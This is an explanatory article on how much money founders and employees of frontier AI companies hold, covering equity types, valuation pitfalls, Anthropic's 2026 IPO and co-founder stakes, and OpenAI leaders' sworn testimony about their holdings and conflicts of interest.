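# How much money frontier AI employees and founders have at stake

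## What is a personal stake in an AI company, and how is it measured?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies pay founders and staff partly in equity, either ownership of part of the company or a right to acquire it. A person's financial exposure is how much their wealth would change if the company did better or worse. This exposure can grow quickly. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion shortly before May 2025 and at $900 billion about a year later, so an award that looked ordinary when granted may now be worth a fortune.

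People ask about these stakes because those who hold them also judge how dangerous AI is and how fast to build it. In its October 2026 filing to offer shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused the company of playing the danger down in that filing, and ranks this first among ten takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz (2026)). It is easier to establish how much money is involved than whether it distorts such judgements, but measuring the amount still requires careful definitions.

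### Shares, options and restricted stock units

A share is one unit of ownership. Anthropic first sold shares to the public at $83 each, so a person with 1,000 shares held a stake worth $83,000 and gained or lost $1,000 for every $1 change in the share price.

Young companies more often give their staff stock options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which companies usually set at the share's estimated value on the day of the award. In an example from Morgan Stanley's *Stock Options 101*, an employee has options to buy 5,000 shares at $10 each, and the market price rises to $15. The employee gains $25,000 by exercising the options, which means buying the shares at $10. If the price had fallen to $8, the employee would not have exercised the options and would have gained nothing.

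A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once specified conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for the share, so 5,000 RSUs are worth $75,000 at a share price of $15 and $40,000 at $8. Companies tend to move from options to RSUs as they grow. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic has given options and, increasingly for later hires, RSUs. OpenAI switched to RSUs in January 2026 from profit participation units, a type of award unique to OpenAI.

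Through vesting, an employee comes to own an award, usually over several years of work. If 4,000 RSUs vest in equal yearly parts over four years, an employee who leaves after one year keeps 1,000 and forfeits 3,000. If the whole award vests on a single date at the end of the fourth year, which Morgan Stanley calls cliff vesting, an employee who leaves a month before that date gets none of it.

### Turning equity into cash

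Equity is paper wealth until its holder sells it. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so many depend on tender offers, which are organised share sales at a set price. Wilson, citing the technology news site The Information, writes that OpenAI completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026 and that employees received more than $9 billion from them.

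Employees can owe tax on shares before they are able to sell them. The US government taxes the gain on one common type of option as ordinary income when the employee exercises it (Fortune, 2025). An employee who exercises 1,000 such options at $3 each when the shares are worth $83 each therefore owes income tax on $80,000. Figures for equity are nearly always before tax.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company and its existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), but the existing holders sold only 23.6 million of these, about 2%. The IPO gave everyone's holding a market price, but relatively few insiders received cash from it.

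A lock-up is a period after an IPO in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares. Anthropic's ends in stages, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Staff, former staff and non-founder directors could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Up to 303 million more shares can be sold from each of December 15 and January 5, then 353 million from each of January 19 and February 2, and 1.7 billion after the company reports its annual results. Employees whose shares are in a later batch can see the market price but can't sell those shares until their batch is released.

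### Which shares go into a valuation

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and that number depends on which shares are counted. After its IPO, Anthropic had about 13.4 billion shares in existence. A fully diluted count also includes the shares that options, RSUs and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) would create.

Anthropic gave no fully diluted share total in its first public filing, but Lichtenberg (2026) calculated one in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The company had put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund and described them as 5% of its fully diluted shares on June 30, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. Anthropic then sold 1.4 billion new shares in the IPO and a simultaneous private sale, bringing the total to roughly 18.4 billion.

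At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares and $1.5 trillion fully diluted. On the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed both kinds of figure, with a market value of $1.27 trillion at a price of $96 next to a headline about a $1.5 trillion company. Neither is wrong, but applying a person's percentage of the fully diluted shares to a valuation that counts only existing shares understates the holding by more than a quarter.

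### Four measures of a stake

One number cannot describe a stake. Four measures together come close:

- The size of the holding, in dollars. For options this is the number of options times the gap between the share price and the exercise price.
- Its sensitivity to the company's value: how much of it disappears, in dollars and as a percentage, if the share price falls by a given amount.
- Its share of the person's total wealth. A holding of $8 million is nearly everything to an engineer with $400,000 in savings, and a small part of the fortune of someone who has already sold $80 million of stock.
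- The conditions on which the person can lose it, such as leaving before it vests.

A smaller stake can be more sensitive to the share price than a larger one, for example when the smaller stake is held in options. Suppose three employees each hold 100,000 units of equity when the share price is $83, and the price then falls by 30%, to $58.10.

| Holding | Value at $83 | Value at $58.10 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
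| 100,000 RSUs | $8.30 million | $5.81 million | $2.49 million (30%) |
| 100,000 options, exercise price $3 | $8.00 million | $5.51 million | $2.49 million (31%) |
| 100,000 options, exercise price $60 | $2.30 million | nothing | $2.30 million (100%) |

In general, a small percentage change in the share price changes the value of an option holding by that percentage multiplied by P/(P − X), where P is the share price and X is the exercise price. The multiplier is 1.04 for the options with a $3 exercise price and 3.6 for those at $60. A 30% rise in the share price would therefore add 31% to the value of the $3 options and more than double the value of the $60 options.

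People who joined early, when the shares were worth little, hold most of the options with low exercise prices. So when the share price falls, a late joiner's options can lose a larger percentage of their value than an early joiner's, even though the late joiner has far less at stake in dollars. The table shows what the options would be worth if exercised immediately, but an option with years left keeps some value even when the share price is below its exercise price, because the shares may recover. Late joiners who receive RSUs avoid this larger percentage loss, because an RSU's value falls by the same percentage as the share price.

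A 30% fall is plausible. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and dropped as low as $73.85 the following week, before closing at $106.45 on November 30, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 4 they reached a record $124.17 and fell back to $114.44 within the first minutes of trading, the Chinese financial daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Between the $73.85 low and the $124.17 record, the value of the options with a $3 exercise price would have risen from $7.1 million to $12.1 million, and that of the options with a $60 exercise price from $1.4 million to $6.4 million.

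### Yearly awards, holdings and averages

Reports on AI pay often confuse what a person receives in a year with what they have accumulated. If an employee receives 10,000 RSUs a year for four years while the share price doubles each year, from $10 to $80, the awards are worth $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $800,000 when made, or $1.5 million in total. By the fourth award, the accumulated 40,000 shares are worth $3.2 million. Stock-based compensation is the accounting cost of the equity a company gives its staff in a year. Dividing it by the number of employees gives average annual equity pay, which can be far less than the value of what employees own when the share price is rising fast.

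Averages also need caution, because a mean may not resemble anybody's holding. Anthropic's final prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers, listed 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values these at $232.5 billion at $83 a share, a mean of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The median, the holding of the employee in the middle of the ranking, could be much lower. If a tenth of the staff held four-fifths of the pool, the other nine-tenths would average under $10 million each, and the mean would still be $43.9 million. Anthropic did not publish the distribution, so the median is unknown.

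The total overstates employees' stake in some ways: it ignores tax and the $5.2 billion that they would have to pay to exercise their options, and it counts RSUs that had not vested. It also understates their stake by omitting shares that they already own outright. Headlines leave out most of these caveats. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), for example, describes the same sum as a "windfall".

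### Why private valuations are rough guides

Before an IPO, the only share price available is usually the one investors paid in the latest funding round. Those investors generally receive preferred shares, which carry extra rights, such as getting their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. Employees hold common shares, or rights to them, without that protection. The usual valuation multiplies the preferred price by the total number of shares, as if common and preferred shares were worth the same.

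The clearest case in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) is the payments company Square. In October 2014, investors bought preferred shares in Square at $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by Square's 388 million fully diluted shares gave a valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised these investors at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in an IPO, ahead of every other shareholder. After accounting for the value of those promises, Gornall and Strebulaev valued the whole company at $2.2 billion. Square went public a year later at $9 a share, and the protected investors received extra shares to make up the difference.

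Employees had no such protection. Square issued many options around that time with an exercise price of $9.11. An employee using the common rule of thumb, the latest round's price minus the exercise price, would have valued each option at $6.34, while the two economists' model gives a value of $2.85. At the IPO price, exercising the options would have brought no gain.

Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 private US companies valued above $1 billion and found that reported valuations exceeded their estimates of fair value by 50% on average, and that common shares were 58% overvalued. Revisions barely changed these results. The overvaluation was 56% for common shares in their 2019 version and 48% for whole companies in the version published in 2020. These are model results from an earlier generation of start-ups, so they don't justify cutting a third from the value of every AI employee's holding.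 Preferred shares usually convert into common shares at an IPO, so the gap between reported and fair value should shrink as a listing approaches.

Some start-ups now sell what is essentially one round at two prices, with a favoured investor paying the lower one. Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter, describes a Starcloud deal in which later buyers paid more than four times the initial price. A valuation based only on the higher price overstates what investors as a group thought the company was worth, and critics say this can hurt employees.

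The other weakness is that few shares change hands. In its last private round, in May and June 2026, Anthropic sold preferred stock equal to about 776 million common shares at $58.90 each, according to Lichtenberg. That was 4.6% of the fully diluted total, yet it set the price used to value the remaining 95%. In this case the private price proved too low, as the public paid $83 five months later. Even the IPO covered only about 8.4% of the shares in existence, so a market price does not guarantee that all the insiders could sell at that price at the same time.

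### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Company filings rank first as evidence because a company that misstates a material fact in an S-1, the document it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before an IPO, is liable to the people who buy the shares. The commission does not vouch for the contents, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Filings are more useful for share counts than for prices. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated two days before trading began, still listed an expected price range of $70 to $78 a share. Filings also cover only the people whom the rules require a company to list. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, but Lichtenberg notes that Mann is absent from the ownership table, so the size of Mann's stake is not public.

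Sworn testimony is the next most reliable source, because a witness who lies about a holding risks prosecution. But witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask, often from memory, and their answers apply to only one date.

Leaked investor documents are less reliable. The figures come from the company, which has reason to be accurate because investors could sue it, but also has reason to overstate its prospects. Outsiders also seldom see the whole document.

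Press estimates vary greatly in reliability. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* relied on unnamed people for its account of planned insider sales, and the prospectus later showed such sales. Other reports are unclear about who received the money. Wilson's headline describes OpenAI and Anthropic staff cashing out $14 billion, but the text attributes that sum to early employees and investors together. Forecasts of value deserve less trust than reports of fact. Before the IPO, the press reported Wall Street estimates valuing Anthropic at roughly $2 trillion, about a third more than its fully diluted value at the IPO price.

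Modelled estimates come last because their results can depend on a single assumption. *Anthropic* (2026), a note by the data firm PitchBook written before Anthropic published its accounts, put the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) at about 44%. With a margin below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's fair value fell by between 70% and 81%. Models trained on past funding rounds can also miss growth that has little precedent in their data. In the data PitchBook uses to train one such model, the median late-stage company grew in value by 17% a year between rounds, while Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in the first half of 2026.

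## How much do the founders and chief executives own?

Each of Anthropic's co-founders owns shares worth about $27 billion. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns between $20 billion and $30 billion of OpenAI, while Sam Altman, its chief executive, owns none of it directly. The Anthropic figures are much more reliable, because the company had to list its founders' shares in its S-1. OpenAI has not gone public, and most of the evidence on its founders' stakes comes from an unsuccessful lawsuit by Elon Musk, another of its founders.

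### Anthropic's seven co-founders

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to start the company in January 2021, and they still hold almost equal stakes. According to the S-1, each held between 231.8 million and 244.2 million shares on September 30, 2026. Lichtenberg calculates that each stake was about 1.4% of the company, fully diluted. The new shares Anthropic sold in the IPO and the founders' own sales have since reduced each stake to about 1.3%.

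The table below values each holding at the spring 2026 private round price ($58.90), the IPO price ($83) and the price in the first minutes of trading on December 4 ($114.44). The last column leaves out the 3.4 million shares that each founder sold in the IPO.

| Co-founder | Role | Shares in the S-1 (millions) | At $58.90 | At $83 | At $114.44, after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $14.4 billion | $20.3 billion | $27.6 billion |
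| Chris Olah | Interpretability research lead | 242.9 | $14.3 billion | $20.2 billion | $27.4 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $14.3 billion | $20.1 billion | $27.3 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair | 241.4 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $27.2 billion |
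| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | 240.6 | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion | $27.2 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | 231.8 | $13.7 billion | $19.2 billion | $26.1 billion |

Together the seven held about $99 billion at the private price, and they now hold about $190 billion.

The seven founders' stakes hardly vary with their jobs. Olah, who leads research into how the models work internally, has slightly more than the chief executive. Differences in their stakes can't explain any disagreement among them about how dangerous AI is or how fast to build it, though the size of the stakes could still push them all in the same direction.

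The share counts need a few small corrections. Each includes about 2.2 million options and 640,000 RSUs that were due to vest within 60 days. The ownership table does not give the options' exercise prices, but even if the options were worthless, a founder's total would fall by less than 1%. The counts exclude awards that vest later, so they may be slightly low. Daniela Amodei's figure includes about 264,500 options and RSUs that belong to her spouse. Dario Amodei's excludes 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them.

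The table has no row for Benjamin Mann, whose stake is undisclosed. The S-1 acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but its references to "co-founders" exclude him. He does not belong to the company through which the other seven hold their controlling vote.

Before the filing, outside estimates were much lower. In February 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cited a Forbes estimate of more than $3.7 billion for each Anthropic co-founder. Each co-founder is now worth at least seven times that on paper. Most of the rise comes from the company's growth, but the Forbes estimate was made without share counts and may also have been too low.

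The value of these holdings also changes by very large amounts from day to day. A founder with 238 million shares gains or loses $238 million each time the share price moves by a dollar. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed at $81.91 on November 24. The German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) puts the price at $121 on December 3, after a 46% rise in five days. The increase from $81.91 to $121 added about $9.3 billion to each founder's holding in nine days. The next morning, a drop from the record high erased $2.3 billion within minutes.

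### What the founders sold in the IPO

Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares at $83 in its IPO, for about $280 million each. The total was $1.963 billion, or about $1.95 billion after the banks' fee and before tax, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026).

Each founder probably agreed to sell $250 million worth of shares, which would explain the figure of 3,378,378. That many shares come to almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the $70 to $78 range that Anthropic had advertised to investors. Strong demand for the IPO then raised the price by 12%.

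In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) suggested that the founders had seen trouble coming, though he conceded that their motives are impossible to determine. The evidence for this reading is weak. Each founder sold about 1.4% of their holding, and someone who expected a collapse would have wanted to sell far more. But the small size of the sale doesn't prove confidence either, because a large sale by founders might have scared buyers away from the IPO. The sale has turned out to be badly timed, since the same shares would have brought each founder about $106 million more at $114.44.

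The sale barely reduced the founders' financial exposure. A typical founder now has roughly $27.5 billion in Anthropic shares and IPO proceeds, 99% of it still in shares. But the proceeds, $280 million before tax, are enough for a founder to live on lavishly even if Anthropic fails.

Tangermann reports that the founders may make much bigger sales, of up to 29% of their holdings, after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results. At $114.44, 29% would be worth close to $8 billion for each founder. All seven have said they intend to give away 80% of their equity, though 凤凰网科技 describes this as voluntary and revocable.

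### What OpenAI's founders disclosed in court

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk as its main donor. Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning OpenAI into a business, and asked for $150 billion in damages and the removal of both men. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Before the verdict, Musk's lawyers questioned OpenAI's leaders under oath about their money.

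After Brockman testified on May 4, most headlines put his OpenAI stake at nearly $30 billion, including AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). His testimony seems to have been less precise. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he put the stake at more than $20 billion and perhaps up to $30 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman* (2026) reports that he agreed it was worth close to $30 billion, which suggests that the figure came from the lawyer's question.

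Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion at the time, so a stake of $20 billion to $30 billion would be 2.3% to 3.5% of the company. This is a rough estimate because the round figures in the testimony may not all be based on the same valuation. Brockman also said that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, had a stake worth over $150 billion, while the foundation's 27% would be worth $230 billion at the $852 billion valuation.

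In September, Forbes estimated Brockman's net worth at $25.5 billion, most of it in OpenAI. This made Brockman the richest newcomer to its list of the 400 wealthiest Americans, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Forbes 400’ün en zengin yeni üyesi* (2026). The estimate includes a $471 million stake in the payments company Stripe, where Brockman worked before OpenAI. That leaves at most about $25 billion for the OpenAI stake, which is in the middle of the range from the testimony.

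Brockman told the court that he had put no money of his own into OpenAI and had never made a $100,000 donation he had promised. He received his stake when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he didn't give $29 billion of the stake to the nonprofit, Brockman answered that he and others had poured "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company after Musk left.

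Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified a week later that his stake was worth about $7 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion*, 2026), or about 0.8% of the company at the same valuation. The stake had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE, so it grew by about $2 billion in six months, after he had left the company. Sutskever was one of the board members who removed Altman as chief executive for five days in 2023.

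### The private notes about money

The trial also produced evidence of a founder thinking about money while deciding what kind of organisation to build. In 2017 OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and its founders were arguing over whether to create a profit-making arm and whether Musk should control it. Brockman wrote in his journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the passage in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial. In the same entry, Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune dates the entry to September 2017, while Forbes dates it to August. So he was weighing both his personal gain and the control of OpenAI as reasons against the deal.

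OpenAI replied in January with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which accuses Musk of quoting the journal selectively and prints longer extracts. Some of these help Brockman, because they record that he and Sutskever thought it would be wrong to push Musk out and counted a well-funded nonprofit among their acceptable outcomes. But the post does not address the line about $1 billion. Brockman testified that the entry expressed a wish for his work to be worth something, and that his financial interests still come second to OpenAI's mission.

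According to the same OpenAI post, during the 2017 negotiations Musk also wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and felt that he deserved majority equity. OpenAI published the post while defending itself against Musk, so the claim needs more caution than a sworn statement would.

The journal is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about money in 2017, but much weaker evidence that money determined any decision. OpenAI's founders also had a practical reason to want a profit-making arm. They expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and doubted that donors would give that much, so even people with no hope of a personal fortune might have wanted a profit-making arm.

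### Sam Altman's unusual position

Fore reports that Altman earned $76,001 as OpenAI's chief executive in 2024. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct equity in the company, and Forbes still listed him as having none in September 2026. Forbes estimated his fortune at $3.3 billion, about an eighth of Brockman's.

In court, Altman confirmed an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran when he co-founded OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The Mendocino Voice reports that Molo challenged him for telling a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity without mentioning this interest. Altman also testified that he gave $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started, and later gave early employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that".

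His larger exposure lies outside the company. A document shown in court listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, valued at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gives the main ones:

- $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant
- $633 million in Stripe
- $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs
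- $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI.

By then he had also sold his Reddit stake, which was worth more than $600 million when the company went public in 2024. OpenAI and Reddit signed a content partnership that May.

Altman's stake in Helion matters most. He invested $375 million in the company in a single funding round in 2021, according to GeekWire. At Helion's private valuation of $5.4 billion, his stake would be a little under a third of the company. Helion has no revenue, so a contract with a customer as large as OpenAI could change what investors will pay for it. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for the deal. The two companies signed a first energy agreement in 2024. Altman said he was recused from it on both sides, and he left Helion's board in March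 2026 while the companies discussed a larger agreement.

This gives Altman a different incentive from a shareholder's. If OpenAI paid Helion $100 million more than its electricity was worth, someone with 3% of OpenAI would lose about $3 million on that stake. Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, and his share of Helion's extra money would be about $30 million. Recusal, the usual protection, keeps an executive out of negotiating and signing a deal, but it does less to stop the executive from suggesting the supplier.

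In May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents ahead of its expected IPO. A House committee also asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest. Altman denies self-dealing.

Brockman has some of the same ties. He disclosed stakes in Cerebras, Helion and the data-centre company CoreWeave, all of which have deals with OpenAI. In 2017 Altman also gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of Altman's family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, wrote at the time that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't put it quite like that. These holdings are small next to his OpenAI stake, but he received the family office share when he had no equity in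 OpenAI.

Altman's financial position could also change quickly. At a valuation of $852 billion, a grant of 1% of OpenAI would be worth $8.5 billion, more than twice his estimated fortune. If he expects such a grant, he already has some financial interest in OpenAI's value that wouldn't appear in a list of his holdings.

### Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis

Musk now holds his stake in xAI through SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, which absorbed xAI and went public in June 2026. On August 5, SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 13% after the market opened, erasing $210 billion of value, according to 每日经济新闻. That implies SpaceX had been worth about $1.6 trillion, so a 1% stake was worth about $16 billion before the fall and $14 billion after.

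Musk testified that he owns about 15% of the car maker Tesla, down from a majority at the start (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). Most estimates put his share of SpaceX well above 15%, but even a 15% share would have been worth about $240 billion before the August fall, roughly nine times an Anthropic founder's stake. Much of the value of his SpaceX stake depends on rockets and satellites, so it overstates what Musk would lose if xAI alone did badly.

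Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014, and now runs Google DeepMind as an executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet. How much Alphabet stock he holds is not publicly known. US rules require a listed company to publish what it pays its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other highest-paid executive officers, and the head of a division can fall outside that group.

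Whatever Hassabis's Alphabet shares are worth, their value depends less on AI than a stake in Anthropic does, because Alphabet also earns money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. If AI models made up a fifth of Alphabet's value and that fifth doubled, its share price would rise by 20%, whereas doubling Anthropic's value would double its founders' holdings. Hassabis also sold DeepMind years before language models became valuable, giving up the chance of a founder's fortune from it. He may well be very rich, but his financial position in 2026 is closer to a senior employee's than to Dario Amodei's.

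### Why a founder's exposure differs from an employee's

An employee with $10 million of Anthropic stock can have as large a fraction of their wealth in the company as a founder does. But a founder can change the share price by deciding when to release a model, which contracts to sign or whether to pause training, while hardly any single employee can affect it.

A decision changes the value of someone's shares by the number they own multiplied by the change in price it causes. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for extra safety tests, and its share price falls by 1% from $114.44. A typical founder loses about $272 million, nearly as much as they received in the IPO, and the seven founders together lose $1.9 billion. An employee with 100,000 RSUs also loses 1%, or about $114,000, but did not make the decision. When that employee reports a safety problem, the report usually has almost no effect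 on the share price or the value of their stock.

The founders' stakes matter more than their number suggests. Anthropic has only seven founders, and they hold less of the company than its employees' options and RSUs represent, but they make many of the decisions that the money might distort, though not alone. According to the Anthropic S-1, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. Those directors could in principle accept a loss that the founders would rather avoid.

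By the same arithmetic, an accident that ruined Anthropic would cost each of its founders $27 billion, which gives them a reason to be careful. But a share price can't fall below zero, so a founder would lose the same amount on the stock whether a disaster destroyed only the company or also did a hundred times more damage to everyone else. Their shares therefore give founders no extra reason to care about the wider damage, though they may have other reasons to.

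Altman probably has more power over OpenAI's value than anyone else, but he gains less from it directly than many of his staff do. His decisions about suppliers can, however, change the value of his own holdings.

### The holdings side by side

The valuations in this table come from different months, and the OpenAI figures are the oldest. Reuters mentions a potential OpenAI IPO at a $1 trillion valuation. If Brockman's stake was worth $30 billion when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, it would be worth about $35 billion at $1 trillion, assuming no dilution from new shares.

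| Person | Holding | Share of company | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders | 228 to 241 million shares, worth $26.1 billion to $27.6 billion | 1.2% to 1.3%, fully diluted | S-1 share counts, minus IPO sales, at the market price | Counts from September 30, 2026; price from December 4, 2026 |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Absent from the S-1 ownership table | October 2026 |
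| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | $20 billion to $30 billion | 2.3% to 3.5% | Sworn testimony | May 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI | About $7 billion | About 0.8% | Sworn testimony | May 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Indirect interest through Y Combinator; over $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI | None directly | Sworn testimony and a court exhibit | May 2026; outside stakes valued at December 31, 2025 |
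| Elon Musk, SpaceX (owner of xAI) | About $16 billion for each 1% of SpaceX | Not verified | Press report of a fall in market value | August 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | None | December 2026 |

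## How much do Anthropic's employees hold?

Anthropic's employees together hold more of the company than its founders do. At the December 4 price of $114.44, staff options and RSUs are worth about $315 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options, compared with about $190 billion for the seven founders' holdings. The staff total averages $59 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees, but a few hundred early hires seem to own most of it, and the median employee probably has about $15 million before tax.

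### The IPO and its first day

On November 10, nine days before trading began, Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares in its public offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Strong demand led the company to increase the number of shares to 1.127 billion and raise the price to $83, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price, according to Anthropic.

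The shares opened at $111.50 and rose further, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives a first-day closing price of $97.17. With about 18.4 billion fully diluted shares, that price values the company at just under $1.8 trillion, matching the valuation in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires*.

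### Where the $232 billion figure comes from

News reports on the IPO put the employees' combined wealth at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, is one of many examples. The figure rests on the number of awards listed in Anthropic's filings. Cameron, using a version filed before the IPO, counts about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, they are worth:

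- Options: 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) = $144 billion
- Other awards: 1.1 billion × $83 = $91 billion
- Total: $235 billion

The final prospectus lists slightly fewer awards, about 2.8 billion. Multiplying them by $83 gives the $232 billion reported in headlines, which doesn't account for the $5.2 billion cost of exercising the options. Subtracting that cost leaves $227 billion, or $42.9 million per employee.

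At least 95% of the options would still be worth something if the shares fell back to $58.90, the price of the spring 2026 private round. If more than 5% had an exercise price that high or higher, the average exercise price would be above $2.91 even if all the other options cost nothing to exercise.

The next table applies the final prospectus's counts to five share prices and subtracts the cost of exercising the options.

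| Date | Share price | All staff awards | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 private round | $58.90 | $160 billion | $30 million |
| IPO | $83.00 | $227 billion | $43 million |
| November 19, first close | $97.17 | $267 billion | $50 million |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $224 billion | $42 million |
| December 4, early trading | $114.44 | $315 billion | $59 million |

Each dollar on the share price adds $2.8 billion to the total and about $530,000 to the average.

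Some reports exaggerated how much staff gained from the IPO. According to the headline of *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026), staff gained $430 billion overnight. But the article's figure, about $433 billion at the first close, includes the co-founders. At $97.17 a share, the founders' remaining 1.66 billion shares and the 2.8 billion staff awards are together worth almost exactly that amount. Most of this wealth also existed on paper before the IPO. Staff awards were worth about $160 billion at the spring price, so they had gained about $107 billion by the end of the first day.

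### Does the average describe current employees?

The $44 million average is the value of the awards divided by the number of current Anthropic employees. A prospectus normally counts all outstanding awards, including options that former employees and consultants still hold, which inflates the average for current staff. The average also leaves out shares that employees already own outright, so in that respect it understates their holdings.

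The lock-up rules allow a rough estimate of how far these two errors cancel out. According to EconoTimes, staff, former staff and other non-founder insiders could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, but no more than 10% of everything the group had locked up. If 315 million is the full 10%, the group held about 3.15 billion shares and awards. That is 350 million more than the awards alone, so these people probably owned about that many shares outright, worth $29 billion at the IPO price.

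If current employees held all 3.15 billion, their average at $83 would be about $48 million after exercise costs. If former staff and the others in the group held a tenth, that average would be $43.5 million, almost the same as the headline figure. Former staff could hold more than a tenth, because somebody who joined in 2021 and left in 2024 may still have a very large stake. If they held a quarter, the average for current employees would be about $36 million.

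Employees other than the co-founders also get Class E shares. According to the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October, these shares carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, so they don't add to anyone's wealth.

Vesting matters more because the prospectus counts include unvested awards. For instance, if a third of the average $42.9 million were unvested, an employee with that average holding would own $28.6 million and would have to keep working at Anthropic to receive the other $14.3 million. The unvested part is usually largest for people who joined recently.

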